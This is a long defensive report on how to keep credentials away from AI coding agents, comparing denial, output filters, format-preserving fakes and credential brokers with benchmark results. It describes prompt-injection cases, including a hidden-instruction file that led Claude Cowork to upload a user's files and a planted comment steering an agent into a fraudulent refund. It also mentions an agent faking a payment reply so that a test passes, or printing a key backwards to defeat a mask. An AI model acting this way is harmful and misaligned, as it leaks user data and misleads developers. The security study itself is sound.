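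That decision is hard because secrets are rare. Suppose a session contains 10,000 strings, five of them secrets, and a classifier catches 98 percent of secrets but wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless strings. It will flag about 100 harmless strings and five secrets, so roughly 95 percent of its alarms will be false. Raising the threshold for flagging a string would reduce the false alarms but miss more secrets. The rates in this example are invented, and the measurements later in this section are weak evidence of how classifiers perform because they come from scanners that rely mainly on rules.

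If another company hosts the classifier, the unfiltered text has to leave the developer's machine for inspection, which may be the disclosure the developer wanted to avoid. An attacker may also be able to plant text that influences the classifier's classifications if it is a language model.

### Telling a leak from normal use

In the skills study, only 6 percent of the skills that contained a suspicious keyword turned out to leak secrets. The researchers searched 17,022 skills for keywords that included key prefixes, general words such as "token", and the commands that programs use to read environment variables. At least one keyword appeared in 8,679 skills. An analysis of the surrounding text and code cut these to 3,156, and trial runs cut them to 1,427. Three reviewers then examined the remaining skills and confirmed leaks in 520. A filter built for the purpose should do better, because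 the keyword list was deliberately broad and many matches were only sentences telling the user to get an API key. The researchers set aside the 8,343 skills without a match, so we don't know how many leaks the keywords missed.

The last step of the study bears on outbound filtering because the monitoring software could not distinguish legitimate transfers of credentials from theft. Of the 1,427 skills that reached the reviewers, 907 were harmless. They had sent a credential somewhere, but their documentation disclosed this and they could not work without doing so. To identify them, the reviewers had to compare what each skill did with what its documentation described.

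The shop would face the same difficulty. Its payment test has to send the test key to the payment company, so a filter that removed the key from every network request would break the test. The filter has to allow the key in requests to that company's address and block it elsewhere, so someone has to list where each secret may go. Commits are simpler to check, because a key almost never belongs in one.

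### How much do real scanners miss?

The most direct measurement comes from a November 2026 study of leaked Claude Code settings by the security company Apiiro. When a user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code may save the exact command in a settings file, including any password in it. Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file in public GitHub repositories and judged that 1,122 of them contained at least one real secret. It then ran two widely used scanners on those 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, according to iTnews, so each missed more than 40 percent. Both scanners missed the same 215 files, or 19 percent.

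Running both scanners helped a good deal. The published counts imply that both caught only 300 of the same files, but together they caught 81 percent of the total. If their misses had been unrelated, about 238 files would have escaped both scanners, slightly more than the 215 that did. The two tools evidently have different weaknesses, so adding a second scanner with different rules seems more useful here than running the same one twice.

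Apiiro identified the 1,122 files with its own detection, which could bias the result in either direction. Files in which Apiiro overlooked a secret do not count as misses, so the scanners may be worse than they appear. But Apiiro judged the values by their format and context without testing whether they worked, as menow.fr noted in *Claude Code*, so some may be harmless values that the scanners were right to ignore. The counts are also of files rather than secrets, so a scanner may have flagged a file for one secret while missing another.

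Settings files full of commands are also hard to scan for secrets. Apiiro's report, quoted in Cybernews's *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, explains that scanners look for a provider's prefix or a long random string. A password typed into a command is "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line", and both scanners mostly let it through. Of the 1,379 distinct secrets in the files, 379 were database passwords. The password causes more of the difficulty than the command does. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives an example of a saved command containing a GitLab access token, which a format rule can find by its prefix.

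GitLab also recommends rejecting the settings file by name, as well as checking each commit's contents. A filename rule works whatever the password looks like, but GitLab applies it only when somebody adds the file, not when they change a copy that the project already tracks. Choosing between blocking by name and checking contents is much like choosing between denial and filtering, except that both checks happen where the data leaves. Blocking by name requires knowing which file is dangerous, and this file's name was public long before most developers had reason to think about it.

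Secrets without a recognisable format are common elsewhere too. Hush Security analysed about 82,000 public MCP configuration files. According to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files*, 55 percent of the secrets hardcoded in them had no format that identified a vendor. Many were tokens for companies' internal servers, for which no outside scanner would have a rule. Format rules alone would have missed the whole 55 percent. Hush found these secrets by using the name next to each value and the value's length, entropy and character types, so they can be detected at least in files where every value has a name.

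Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports a scan of 224 million public repositories that found 543,699 credentials still working in July 2026. GitHub checks new uploads for known credential formats and blocks matches by default. Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halves the rate at which credentials of the recognised types reach public code. But 51.8 percent of the working credentials were of types that the check does not recognise.

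These studies put the share of hard-to-recognise secrets at around half, but all of them looked at secrets that had already leaked. GitHub's check had already removed some of the easy cases, which raised the share of hard ones. As a rough correction, suppose the check had halved the number of recognisable secrets in Hush's sample. Without it, there would have been 90 recognisable secrets for every 55 without a vendor format, and the share without a vendor format would have been 38 percent instead of 55. A filter on a developer's own machine receives the text before anyone has removed the easy cases, so it should miss a smaller share than these studies suggest. It would still miss many secrets if it relied on formats alone.

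The tool NovaFabric records an agent's session for later audit and removes secrets from the files before sealing the record. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) lists what the tool's scanner misses, including private keys in a common text format, two kinds of login tokens, passwords, connection strings, several cloud providers' keys and most personal data. An automatic test keeps the list consistent with the scanner's rules. With such a list, the shop's developer could find out in a minute that the filter would miss the database password.

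After redacting the files, NovaFabric scans them again and stores the result with the record. The second scan can detect a failed replacement, but if it uses the same rules as the first, it cannot detect a password that the first scan missed. A clean result therefore means only that no text matching the rules remains. The filter also cleans only the record, and the model has already received the original text during the session.

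A filter can create new risks because it has to open whatever files the agent's programs leave behind. In earlier versions of NovaFabric, a program could plant a link among the session's files that caused the scanner to overwrite a file elsewhere on the machine. The current version removes such links and marks the record as tampered with.

### Twenty appearances of one key

An agent working on the payment fault might run the test twenty times, and the key might appear in the output each time. If the filter catches each appearance with probability 0.95, and the misses are independent, it catches all twenty with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The shop would then have about a 0.64 chance of leaking the key at least once.

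In practice, though, a filter that misses a secret once tends to miss it again, which changes the result. A filter might always catch 19 out of every 20 types of secret and never catch the twentieth. Its average catch rate is also 0.95, but its chance of catching all twenty appearances of a secret of a random type is 0.95, compared with 0.36 for the first filter. In the remaining cases it misses all twenty. Both filters miss one appearance in twenty on average, but the second filter's misses are concentrated on a few secrets.

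For this kind of filter, the number of different types of secret matters more than how often secrets appear. If a project has three secrets of unrelated types, the chance that the filter covers all of them is 0.95³, or about 0.86. With twenty such types, the chance falls to about 0.36, even if each secret appears only once.

Most real filters fall somewhere between the two. A rule that depends on the name next to a value will catch `shop2026` every time a program prints `.env` but miss it every time the database program prints it in an error message. A classifier's answer may change with the surrounding text. After a single miss, the secret stays in the context and the transcript, even if the filter catches every later appearance.

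If a filter misses secrets in a repeatable way, a developer can find those misses in advance. The shop's developer could replace each of the three secrets with a dummy of the same form, run the payment test, make it fail in a few different ways, and search the filtered output for the dummies. If the filter misses a dummy, it will almost certainly miss the real secret in the same place. If it catches them all, this is evidence only about those three secrets in those messages, not about errors the developer didn't test.

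### Altered secrets

An average catch rate is a poor guide to how well a filter stops an attacker, who chooses the form of a secret deliberately. Format rules and exact matching both compare characters, so they miss a secret that has changed form, even if the recipient can easily restore it. Because the agent can write code and rephrase text, an attacker who controls its instructions can ask for such a change in many ways. A filter can undo the most common transformations before it searches, but its developers cannot list every possible one.

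Secrets also change form even when no attacker is involved. Programs encode values to send them over a network, break long lines to fit a screen, and shorten values in their logs. In the skills study, one developer had stored an encoded secret in a skill's source code. Anyone could reverse the encoding, but a rule that looked for the original characters would have missed the secret.

The unpublished models in Roy's flow solver are harder to protect than any key, because an agent that had read one could explain the method without repeating a line of the code. That explanation might be as valuable to a competitor as the file. To block it, a filter would have to determine whether a paragraph about chemical reactions reveals something unpublished, and even the people who wrote the model might disagree about that.

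## How much useful work does each approach cost?

Suppose the shop's developer denies the agent access to `.env` and asks again why the payment test fails. The agent can still read the code that loads the keys. Many projects also contain a template, often named `.env.example`, which lists the variables without their values. The agent can compare those names with the ones in the code and find a misspelling. If the developer or an automated service runs the test with the real key, the agent can read the error message and suggest a fix.

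The agent can't see that the test key lost its last character when somebody copied it, or that somebody pasted the live key on the wrong line. It also can't tell whether the key belongs to a different account at the payment company. Reading the file wouldn't answer that either, because sixteen random characters don't identify an account. Somebody has to send the key to the payment company and look at the reply, which an agent holding the key could do by itself.

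Denying access therefore loses almost no useful work if the fault is in the code, but it takes some of the developer's time if the fault is in a value. The agent could write a short script that prints only the prefix and length of each key, and the developer could run it and report the result. This takes a few minutes and requires the developer to be there.

According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), some ordinary work stops if the harness refuses to open a project's own secret files or asks before opening them. If the harness leaves them readable, the work continues, but injected text can steer the agent into reading them. The paper's design also removes variables with secret-like names from the environment of every command, so a tool that needs a token must get it through an explicit approval. The shop's payment test would fail under this rule until the developer approved the test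 key.

### Studies close to the question

To measure how much work denying access prevents, researchers could give the same agents the same tasks twice, once with the secret files readable and once with them hidden. No published study seems to have done this. Roy's record of refusals comes from real work but has no comparison group.

*CapSeal* (2026) compares agents that held a secret directly with agents that used it through a broker. Legitimate requests succeeded every time in both groups. But the test had only one legitimate scenario for web requests and one for remote logins, both scripted, and it didn't include agents that couldn't use the secret at all.

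In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), an agent completed 48 of 54 legitimate tasks (88.9 percent) with a policy check and a sandbox limiting where it could write. The six failures occurred because the policy check allowed writing to the workspace and the temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed it only in the session's working folder. Mismatched controls can evidently block more legitimate work than necessary.

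An agent may also lose less useful work if it can ask for more access. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a monitor that starts an agent with a narrow set of files and grants access to others under rules written in advance. For example, an agent adding a timeout setting to one source file may get access to a second file when the change extends to it, and lose that access when the tests pass. In controlled tasks, such grants let agents do legitimate work that a fixed narrow set had blocked. The method suits ordinary project files better than secrets, because withdrawing access to a file doesn't remove its contents from the agent's context. If the shop's agent read the test key under a temporary grant, the key would stay in its context after the grant ended.

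### Boundary-Bench

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on how much restrictions reduce a coding agent's useful work. The paper introduces Boundary-Bench, a tool that adds security restrictions to an existing set of tests, and applies it to Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. Twelve pairs of model and harness attempted every task three times at each of three policy levels, for a total of 9,612 runs.

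At the control level, the agents had administrator rights, an open network connection and a writable disk. The second level removed the administrator rights. The strictest level also limited network access to a fixed list of 205 domains that developers commonly use, and made the disk read-only outside the project folder and a few working folders. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so when they hit one, they saw an ordinary system error.

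None of the levels hid a file. The researchers designed the file restrictions to prevent tampering, so "reads remain available everywhere", according to the appendix. An agent in the shop could print `.env` even under the strictest policy. The results therefore measure how much hardening in general reduces useful work, through limits on the network, writing and privilege, but not the effect of hiding secrets.

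The table shows how each pair changed between the control level and the strictest policy. Costs are what the researchers paid for the model's work. Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy, so the table also gives the changes for the other 82.

| Model (harness) | Success at control level | Success change, 89 tasks (points) | Success change, 82 tasks (points) | Cost change, 89 tasks | Cost change, 82 tasks |
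|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex CLI) | 83.9% | −9.7 | −3.2 | +29% | +24% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Codex CLI) | 79.0% | −15.7 | −9.7 | +23% | +24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (Codex CLI) | 71.9% | −18.0 | −12.2 | +16% | +9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) | 73.4% | −18.3 | −13.5 | +21% | +20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | 74.9% | −11.6 | −4.1 | +33% | +21% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Claude Code) | 79.0% | −11.2 | −4.0 | +19% | +11% |
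| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 77.5% | −12.3 | −6.1 | +35% | +36% |
| Kimi K3 (Terminus-2) | 72.3% | −17.6 | −12.2 | +47% | +20% |
| GLM-5.2 (Terminus-2) | 73.4% | −17.6 | −13.0 | +31% | +8% |
| Qwen3.7 Max (Terminus-2) | 56.9% | −16.5 | −11.8 | +34% | +25% |
| MiniMax M3 (Terminus-2) | 59.6% | −15.4 | −10.9 | +36% | +5% |
| Grok 4.5 (Grok Build) | 82.0% | −7.1 | −2.4 | +167% | +68% |

Across all 89 tasks, every pair's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost rose, by 16.0 to 167.3 percent. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate and by far the largest rise in cost, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 points and had the smallest rise in cost. With three runs per task, small differences between pairs mean little. The results also depend on the harness. Grok 4.5 lost 7.1 points in Grok Build and 13.9 in Codex CLI.

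Six of the seven impossible tasks told the agent to write somewhere that the policy had made read-only, such as a system folder. The seventh needed a file from a website outside the permitted list. Without these seven tasks, the losses range from 2.4 to 13.5 points. These figures are slightly too high because some automatic checks looked for a program only in a system folder and failed agents that had built it correctly elsewhere. With corrected checks, the average loss on the 82 possible tasks falls from 8.6 to 7.4 points. The level that removed only administrator rights already had a loss of 5.6 points, about three quarters of that average.

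An agent can spend a lot of money on a task it cannot complete. The published totals imply that the seven impossible tasks together cost Grok 4.5 $1.28 at the control level and $47.85 under the strictest policy. That increase accounts for 60 percent of the model's total rise in cost. The shop's agent might waste money in the same way if the fault were in a key it couldn't read. A refusal message with instructions to stop and report back might prevent some of this waste, but Boundary-Bench did not test such messages.

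On the 82 possible tasks, the share of runs in which the agent gave up rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 percent, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0 to 16.4 percent and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8 to 15.5 percent. Successful runs also used 26 percent more tokens, the units of text in which providers charge. To find the source of the added cost, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks at the control level and again under the strictest policy. The median cost of a run roughly tripled on both tasks, while the success rate held steady on one and fell from 90 to 29 percent on the other. In nearly all cases, the extra cost came from building a workaround, such as compiling a set of tools from source because the agent could not install it normally.

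A wrong solution may be worse for a developer than a run that times out, because somebody has to notice that it's wrong. If the shop's agent had no usable key, it could replace the payment company's reply with a fixed one, and the payment test would then pass whether or not the key works.

The most useful result for a developer is that the losses were predictable. Terminal-Bench includes a worked solution for each task, and Davidovich and colleagues ran these solutions under the strictest policy. On the 50 tasks where the original solution still worked, the agents' success rate fell only from 73.8 to 71.8 percent. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent, and the average cost was 2.59 times the control level. The two groups were about equally hard before the restrictions. The shop's developer could try a similar test by copying the project, removing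 `.env`, and running the usual build and tests. Denying access is likely to reduce success or raise costs at the steps that fail.

The agents also reacted differently to different errors. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 refusals each, many from repeated attempts to reach the same site (some of which may have been automatic retries by other software). The researchers found no repeated attempts after an error about permissions or a read-only disk. A refused read of `.env` would produce the second type of error, so it might not start a long series of retries. The agent might still look for another route to the contents, which would be a safety problem as well as wasted work.

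### Fakes that keep their shape

An output filter replaces each secret it removes, and the choice of replacement affects how well the agent can work. Generic redaction uses the same marker for every secret. A typed placeholder, such as `[live payment key]`, names the kind of value removed. Format-preserving substitution inserts a random fake with the same form as the original, so a test key becomes another string that starts with `pay_test_`, followed by sixteen random letters and digits.

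*SlotGuard* tests all three. The tool it describes runs inside the harness on the developer's machine and handles each secret as follows.

1. When a tool returns text, SlotGuard searches it for secrets, using rules for known key formats, variable assignments, passwords in web addresses and similar patterns.
2. It replaces each secret with a fake and records the pair in a table that stays on the machine. If the secret appears again in the session, it gets the same fake.
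3. The provider's model receives the text with the fakes and works out the next step.
4. If the model requests a command that contains a fake, SlotGuard checks that the fake is in its table and supplies the real value to the local program, without writing it into the text that goes to the provider.

SlotGuard also hides private details that don't grant access, such as user names and document titles in file paths. It turns `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` into `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. The path given to the model no longer shows who owns the file or what it is about, but still shows that it is a PDF in a folder called `legal`.

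The fake itself gives away little. SlotGuard keeps certain features of the secret, such as its prefix, length and set of characters, and ideally picks the fake uniformly from all strings with those features:

z ~ Uniform(F_m)

Here m stands for the features kept, F_m for the set of strings that have them, and z for the fake. For the shop's test key, F_m contains 62¹⁶, or about 4.8 × 10²⁸, strings. Somebody who sees the fake learns that the real value is a test key with sixteen random characters, but not what those characters are, though the surrounding text may reveal more.

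To see why the shape matters, suppose the agent is looking into a database fault and reads this line:

```
DATABASE_URL=postgres://shop:shop2026@db.internal/orders
```

Generic redaction might leave only `DATABASE_URL=[REDACTED]`, which would keep the agent from seeing that the line names the wrong server or database. A typed placeholder for the password alone would leave those names visible. But developers use similar markers in templates to show where a value belongs, so the agent might infer that the password was never filled in and try to fix a line that was fine. A fake password such as `mkvt4831` keeps the line in its normal form, so it looks complete. The agent can copy the line into a command, and SlotGuard puts the real password back before the command runs.

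The researchers ran 200 workflow tasks on four models, using unfiltered text and three methods of replacing sensitive values. One method, typed placeholders, followed the rules of an existing tool, VibeGuard.

| Tasks solved with | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi-K2.6 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| SlotGuard | 89.5% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 93.5% |
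| Typed placeholders | 38.5% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| Generic redaction | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

With SlotGuard, two models scored the same as they did without filtering, a third came within two points, and DeepSeek completed 21 fewer of the 200 tasks. The filter adds almost no delay, since rewriting a typical step takes about 14 microseconds. An optional local model that looks for sensitive names takes about three quarters of a second.

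The low success rate for generic redaction, 2.5 percent, probably reflects the tasks as much as the redaction. All four models solved exactly five of the 200 tasks, which suggests that most tasks required an answer containing a particular path or value, and no software can recover those from an opaque marker. Redaction should interfere much less with an agent looking for a misspelt variable name, because that agent doesn't need to return the key.

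The tasks also mix secrets with file paths, and the published results for the four models don't separate the two. In a second test, built from office tasks in an existing benchmark, SlotGuard again came close to the unfiltered result, with a success rate of 87.5 to 95.0 percent compared with 90.0 to 95.0 percent. But all 160 items involved choosing the right file, so this test doesn't cover passwords or keys. The best evidence on the separate parts is a trial of 12 tasks on a small model. The full version completed ten tasks. It completed six without the fake secrets, and six when it stopped preserving the ends of paths. These differences suggest that both parts help, but twelve tasks are too few to say how much each contributes.

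A study of chat assistants provides some independent support. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) replaced names, addresses and other personal details in 1,123 queries. On a measure of similarity in meaning, realistic substitutes scored 94.85 percent and placeholders labelled by type scored 81.59 percent. A high similarity score doesn't guarantee a useful answer, though, and the system has to make an exception when the answer depends on the real value. If somebody asks for restaurants near an address, a fake address in another city would make the answer useless, so the software only changes the house number slightly.

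The same limit applies in the shop. The table shows which faults the agent could detect from the text it can read, without running the test. In the last column, the fake is assumed to keep the key's prefix and length.

| Fault | `.env` denied | Typed placeholder | Format-preserving fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code uses a misspelt variable name | Yes, from the template | Yes | Yes |
| The live key is on the test key's line | No | Yes, from the label | Yes, from the prefix |
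| The test key is one character short | No | No | Yes |
| The test key has expired or belongs to another account | No | No | No |

In the third row, a rule that looks for sixteen characters after the prefix won't match a key with fifteen, so the agent sees the damaged key unless another rule catches it. For the last row, someone has to use the key. SlotGuard can help because the payment test runs locally with the real value and the agent can read the error message.

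Information that an agent has to understand is harder to replace. In *RedacBench* (2026), eleven language models removed sensitive information from text, and with every model and method, more secure redaction left the text less useful. Roy's unpublished material models have the same problem, because an agent can't improve an equation if it sees a fake one instead.

### The 23.5 percent

To test how well SlotGuard hides secrets, the researchers planted 852 credentials in 200 artificial sessions. Some appeared whole, some inside longer strings, some altered, and some in pieces. Typed placeholders leaked 23.5 percent of the credentials, as did format-preserving fakes used alone. The full version of SlotGuard leaked none.

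The entire difference comes from keys in pieces. A program that breaks long lines might print the shop's test key like this:

```
pay_test_m3Hc6YdR
1pGs5JfW
```

Neither line matches a rule that expects sixteen characters after the prefix, but anyone who reads both can join them. The test contained 200 split keys, and the two simpler methods leaked all of them. Those keys account for the full 23.5 percent leak rate (200 of 852), so both methods must have caught every other planted credential. Whether a method replaced secrets with labels or fakes made no difference, because both failed to find the split keys. SlotGuard's full version also keeps a record of how protected values relate to their fragments, simple variants and later mentions, which allowed it to catch the split keys.

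The 23.5 percent figure therefore depends on how many split keys the researchers put in the test. With 20 split keys among 852, and everything else unchanged, the simpler methods would have leaked 2.3 percent. Nobody seems to have measured how often real programs split a key, so neither number is a good estimate for the shop.

SlotGuard's result of zero also comes from tests on planted secrets of kinds that the researchers chose. Widely used scanners did much worse on the real settings files in Apiiro's study, but the *SlotGuard* paper doesn't compare SlotGuard with such scanners. It also doesn't test SlotGuard on naturally occurring secrets or against someone trying to reconstruct the originals from the remaining text. The researchers acknowledge all three gaps.

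They also assume that the adversary is a provider that runs the model correctly but may keep what it receives. That assumption fits a developer who has promised not to share the database password with an outside company, but it doesn't cover prompt injection, which SlotGuard does not claim to stop. If injected text causes the agent to send the fake key to an attacker's server, the software that restores real values for local commands could put the real key into the request.

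### Comparing the two sets of figures

DeepSeek lost 10.5 points under SlotGuard, and the agents in Boundary-Bench lost between 7.1 and 18.3. These figures don't show that filtering reduces useful work about as much as denial does, or slightly less, because Boundary-Bench did not deny access to any file that an agent tried to read.

The tasks differ as well. Without restrictions, the agents in Boundary-Bench solved between 57 and 84 percent of their tasks, many of which took long sequences of commands. Three of the four models in *SlotGuard* solved every unfiltered task, and two took less than a second on average to finish a filtered one, so these were probably short exchanges. A fake that causes no trouble in one exchange might confuse an agent over fifty steps. No model appears in both studies, and the protections address different dangers. SlotGuard keeps secrets from the provider, while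 the Boundary-Bench policies limit what a program can change or contact. Because of these differences, subtracting one loss from the other would not give a meaningful result.

Neither study measures outbound filtering. *CredLeakBench* (2026) comes closest by testing whether seven models disclose credentials to illegitimate destinations such as phishing sites. Restrictive policies could reduce disclosure by making the agents less willing to act at all, whereas explicitly checking the destination could improve both security and the completion of legitimate tasks. This gives some support to a filter that lets the shop's test key reach the payment company and blocks it elsewhere. However, the agents that avoided a phishing site rarely went on to finish the task through a trusted one.

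Comparisons within each study are more informative than comparisons between them, because each study holds the tasks and the model fixed. In Boundary-Bench, the policy reduced useful work mainly on tasks whose usual solution needed something it had removed. In *SlotGuard*, hiding a value reduced useful work only slightly when the replacement kept the features that the task depended on. Both results suggest that a developer should ask whether a task needs a secret's name, its form, the ability to use it, or its exact characters.

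A direct test would give the same agents a set of broken projects under four conditions: a readable `.env`, a denied one, one with typed placeholders and one with format-preserving fakes. The projects would need faults in both the code and the `.env` values, in roughly the proportions that developers encounter. If every fault were a misspelt variable name, denying access would appear not to hinder the agents.

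## Can an agent use a secret without reading it?

An expired test key looks just like a working one, so checking whether a key has expired requires sending it to the payment company and reading the reply. The agent doesn't have to hold the key, because a broker, a trusted program that uses secrets on the agent's behalf, can send it.

Suppose the shop's developer moves the test key from `.env` to a broker that runs outside the agent's sandbox, under a different user account. The agent can then check the key as follows.

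1. The agent asks the broker to send a small test charge to the payment company's practice system. The request includes an amount and an address, but no key.
2. The broker looks for the address in a list of places where this key may go, and refuses the request if it isn't there.
3. The broker adds the key and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
4. The payment company replies, and the broker removes any copy of the key from the reply.
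5. The broker returns the rest to the agent.

If the reply is an expired-key error, the agent has found the fault without the key appearing in its context or the transcript. Anthropic recommends this pattern for agents that call outside services. It also gives the developer one place to store credentials and log every request.

### Getting the request to the broker

The shop's payment test is an ordinary program that reads a key from `.env` and contacts the payment company directly. To use a broker, the developer has to either rewrite the test or route its traffic through the broker. Encryption complicates routing, because a program between the test and the payment company receives only encrypted data and can't add a key to it.

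Anthropic describes two solutions. The agent can call a custom tool, which passes the request to a service outside the sandbox that makes the encrypted connection. Or the broker can decrypt the traffic, add the key and encrypt it again. For this, the developer has to install a certificate that makes programs in the sandbox accept the broker in place of the real server. The second solution works for any web-based service, but some programs ignore the setting that directs traffic to the broker. The built-in web request function of Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores it by default.

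Docker's sandboxes make the change easier for existing programs. The developer puts a placeholder wherever a program expects the credential, and a proxy replaces it with the real value only in requests to hosts the developer has listed. The shop's `.env` could therefore contain a placeholder for the test key, and the payment test would run unchanged. If a command contacted an attacker's server, it would send only the placeholder, whereas SlotGuard might insert the real key.

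### What the broker has to guarantee

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe a commercial broker called Corvic Security Vault and the properties it needs. The agent's code must not be able to observe the key, whether in environment variables, on disk or in its own outgoing requests. The key must go only to the service it belongs to. And the agent must have no other credential within reach that could take the key's place. (They add a fourth property, central management of credentials, which is more about administration than secrecy.)

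When the destination is fixed, the model doesn't have to make the difficult judgment of whether to submit a login. The models in *CredLeakBench* make that judgment from a page's address, text and form fields. A broker only compares the address with its list, and a phishing site's address won't match, however well the site imitates the payment company.

Data can still leave through an approved address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack, reported by an outside party, on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's servers. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork needs to contact those servers. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that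 accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. An attacker could do the same to the shop by opening an account with its payment company. So besides adding the right key to requests, a broker should reject any request that already contains one.

Credentials left in ordinary files can undermine the third property. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports an audit of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The audit found 12 API keys in one agent's shell start-up file, and on two machines every process could read the file with the stored credentials. A broker does little to protect a key that the agent can also find in such a file. Maiti proposes keeping all of each agent's credentials in a separate container beside it. The company had not yet moved to this design, so the paper's 90 days of operation don't test it.

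Cloud computers add a less visible source of credentials, the metadata service. On many of them, any program can get a temporary login by sending a request to this service at a fixed internal address. An agent on such a machine may have access to a cloud account that nobody meant to give it.

### Supplying the secret to a command

*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit for building coding agents. Its SecretRegistry lets an agent refer to a secret by name. When the agent runs a command that contains the name, the tool supplies the value to that command as an environment variable, then replaces the value with a fixed mask wherever it appears in the output. The registry can also fetch a fresh token when needed, and the developer can change a secret during a session.

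This works with any program that reads environment variables, so in the shop it could supply the database password as easily as the test key. But the real value reaches a command that the agent wrote, so the agent could get past the mask by having the command print the key backwards. The command could also send the key to another server, since the registry itself doesn't restrict where the key can go. SecretRegistry is therefore closer to result redaction by exact matching than to a broker. OpenHands says in its guide that the masking prevents accidental exposure, which seems fair.

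Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a similar tool for its secret store. The agent writes a reference to the secret, and a wrapper script fills in the value when the command runs. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* calls this "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary". If the agent's account has permission to read the store, the agent can still retrieve the plain value, so AWS also advises restricting the account.

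### Having the broker perform the operation

CapSeal keeps the real value away from every program the agent controls. The agent first asks permission for one narrow kind of action, such as sending one type of request to one address. If the broker's policy allows it, the agent receives a handle that expires and works only in that session. To use the handle, the agent submits the contents of the request. The broker checks the address and the size and form of the contents, and adds the key only if everything matches. In the shop, the broker could accept a test charge with an amount and a currency but refuse a request with an extra field naming a bank account.

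The second operation is running commands on another machine over SSH, the standard protocol for remote logins. Developers often let programs use an SSH key without reading it, through a helper that signs login requests. *CapSeal* avoids this because it is hard to limit what a program can do with the helper, and the program might log in to any machine that accepts the key. Instead, the broker runs the command itself, after comparing it with an approved template and checking the remote machine's identity.

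The evaluation supports only part of this design. When scripted prompts asked for the key over HTTP, the protocol of ordinary web requests, CapSeal never leaked it, while two comparison systems that held the key directly leaked it in every run (100 per test, judging from the reported confidence intervals). Over SSH, none of the three leaked anything. Other prompts asked for an authenticated request to a forbidden address or for a forbidden command, and these failed under every system, including the two without a broker. The evaluation therefore provides no evidence that CapSeal's restrictions stop misuse that direct access would allow. Because the researchers scripted the runs, the comparison systems' 100 percent leak rate is also weak evidence of how often real agents leak.

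Speed is less of a concern. The median web request took 0.309 milliseconds through CapSeal and 0.160 directly, while an SSH command took 7.678 milliseconds instead of 7.470. These figures come from local servers, with the SSH connection already open, so they exclude most of the delay in real requests. The extra time would still hardly matter, because Maiti puts a model's response time at half a second to three seconds.

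### Corvic's vault

In Corvic's vault, the developer sets up a connector for each service. The connector records the service's address, the secret and where the secret goes in a request. The agent's code receives only the connector's identifier. When the code sends a request to the recorded address, the vault adds the secret outside the agent's process.

Kenney and colleagues tested the vault on 27 September 2026 by running fixed probes inside its Python sandbox, with expected results defined in advance. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code contained no credential, so the vault must have supplied one. The probes found no credential in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 places on disk where programs often keep keys.

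The other probes checked whether credentials went to the wrong place. The researchers contacted three echo services, which send back whatever request they receive, and none received the credential. A request to OpenAI failed because it carried no key. The two metadata addresses they tried did not respond. All 16 probes, including these, gave the expected result.

A second connector, for the economic data service FRED, did not work. The vault was set up to put the key in a request header, but FRED expects it in the web address, so FRED replied that the key was missing. Nothing leaked. The researchers scored security separately from whether a connector worked, so the failure doesn't reduce the 16. But it weakens the FRED half of the test, because only the GitHub connector showed that there was a working credential to leak.

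All five authors work for Corvic, and they chose the probes themselves. They describe the test as a small functional check and say it can't be used to estimate how often the vault would fail. The probes were also fixed code, not an agent trying to get at the key. The authors didn't test redirects, an important case in which a server tells the caller to try another address. If a broker follows a redirect and sends the key along, checking the first address doesn't protect the key.

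The table summarises how the three designs differ.

| | SecretRegistry | CapSeal | Corvic's vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives the real value | The command the agent wrote | The broker | The vault |
| Limit on where the value can go | None in the registry itself | One host and path for HTTP, one host and user for SSH | One host |
| What it works with | Programs that read environment variables | Web requests and SSH commands | Services with a connector |

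CapSeal's tighter control makes it harder to use with the shop's database password. SecretRegistry could supply the password to an existing program, but CapSeal's prototype has no operation for database connections. Somebody would have to build one, or run approved queries on the database server over SSH.

### The confused deputy

None of these designs can determine whether a permitted request should be made. Suppose the developer also gives the broker the live key, and an attacker plants a comment in the payment library instructing the agent to refund a recent order to the attacker's card. The agent sends the request, and the broker adds the live key because the address is the payment company's. The attacker receives the money, although neither the attacker nor the agent has seen the key.

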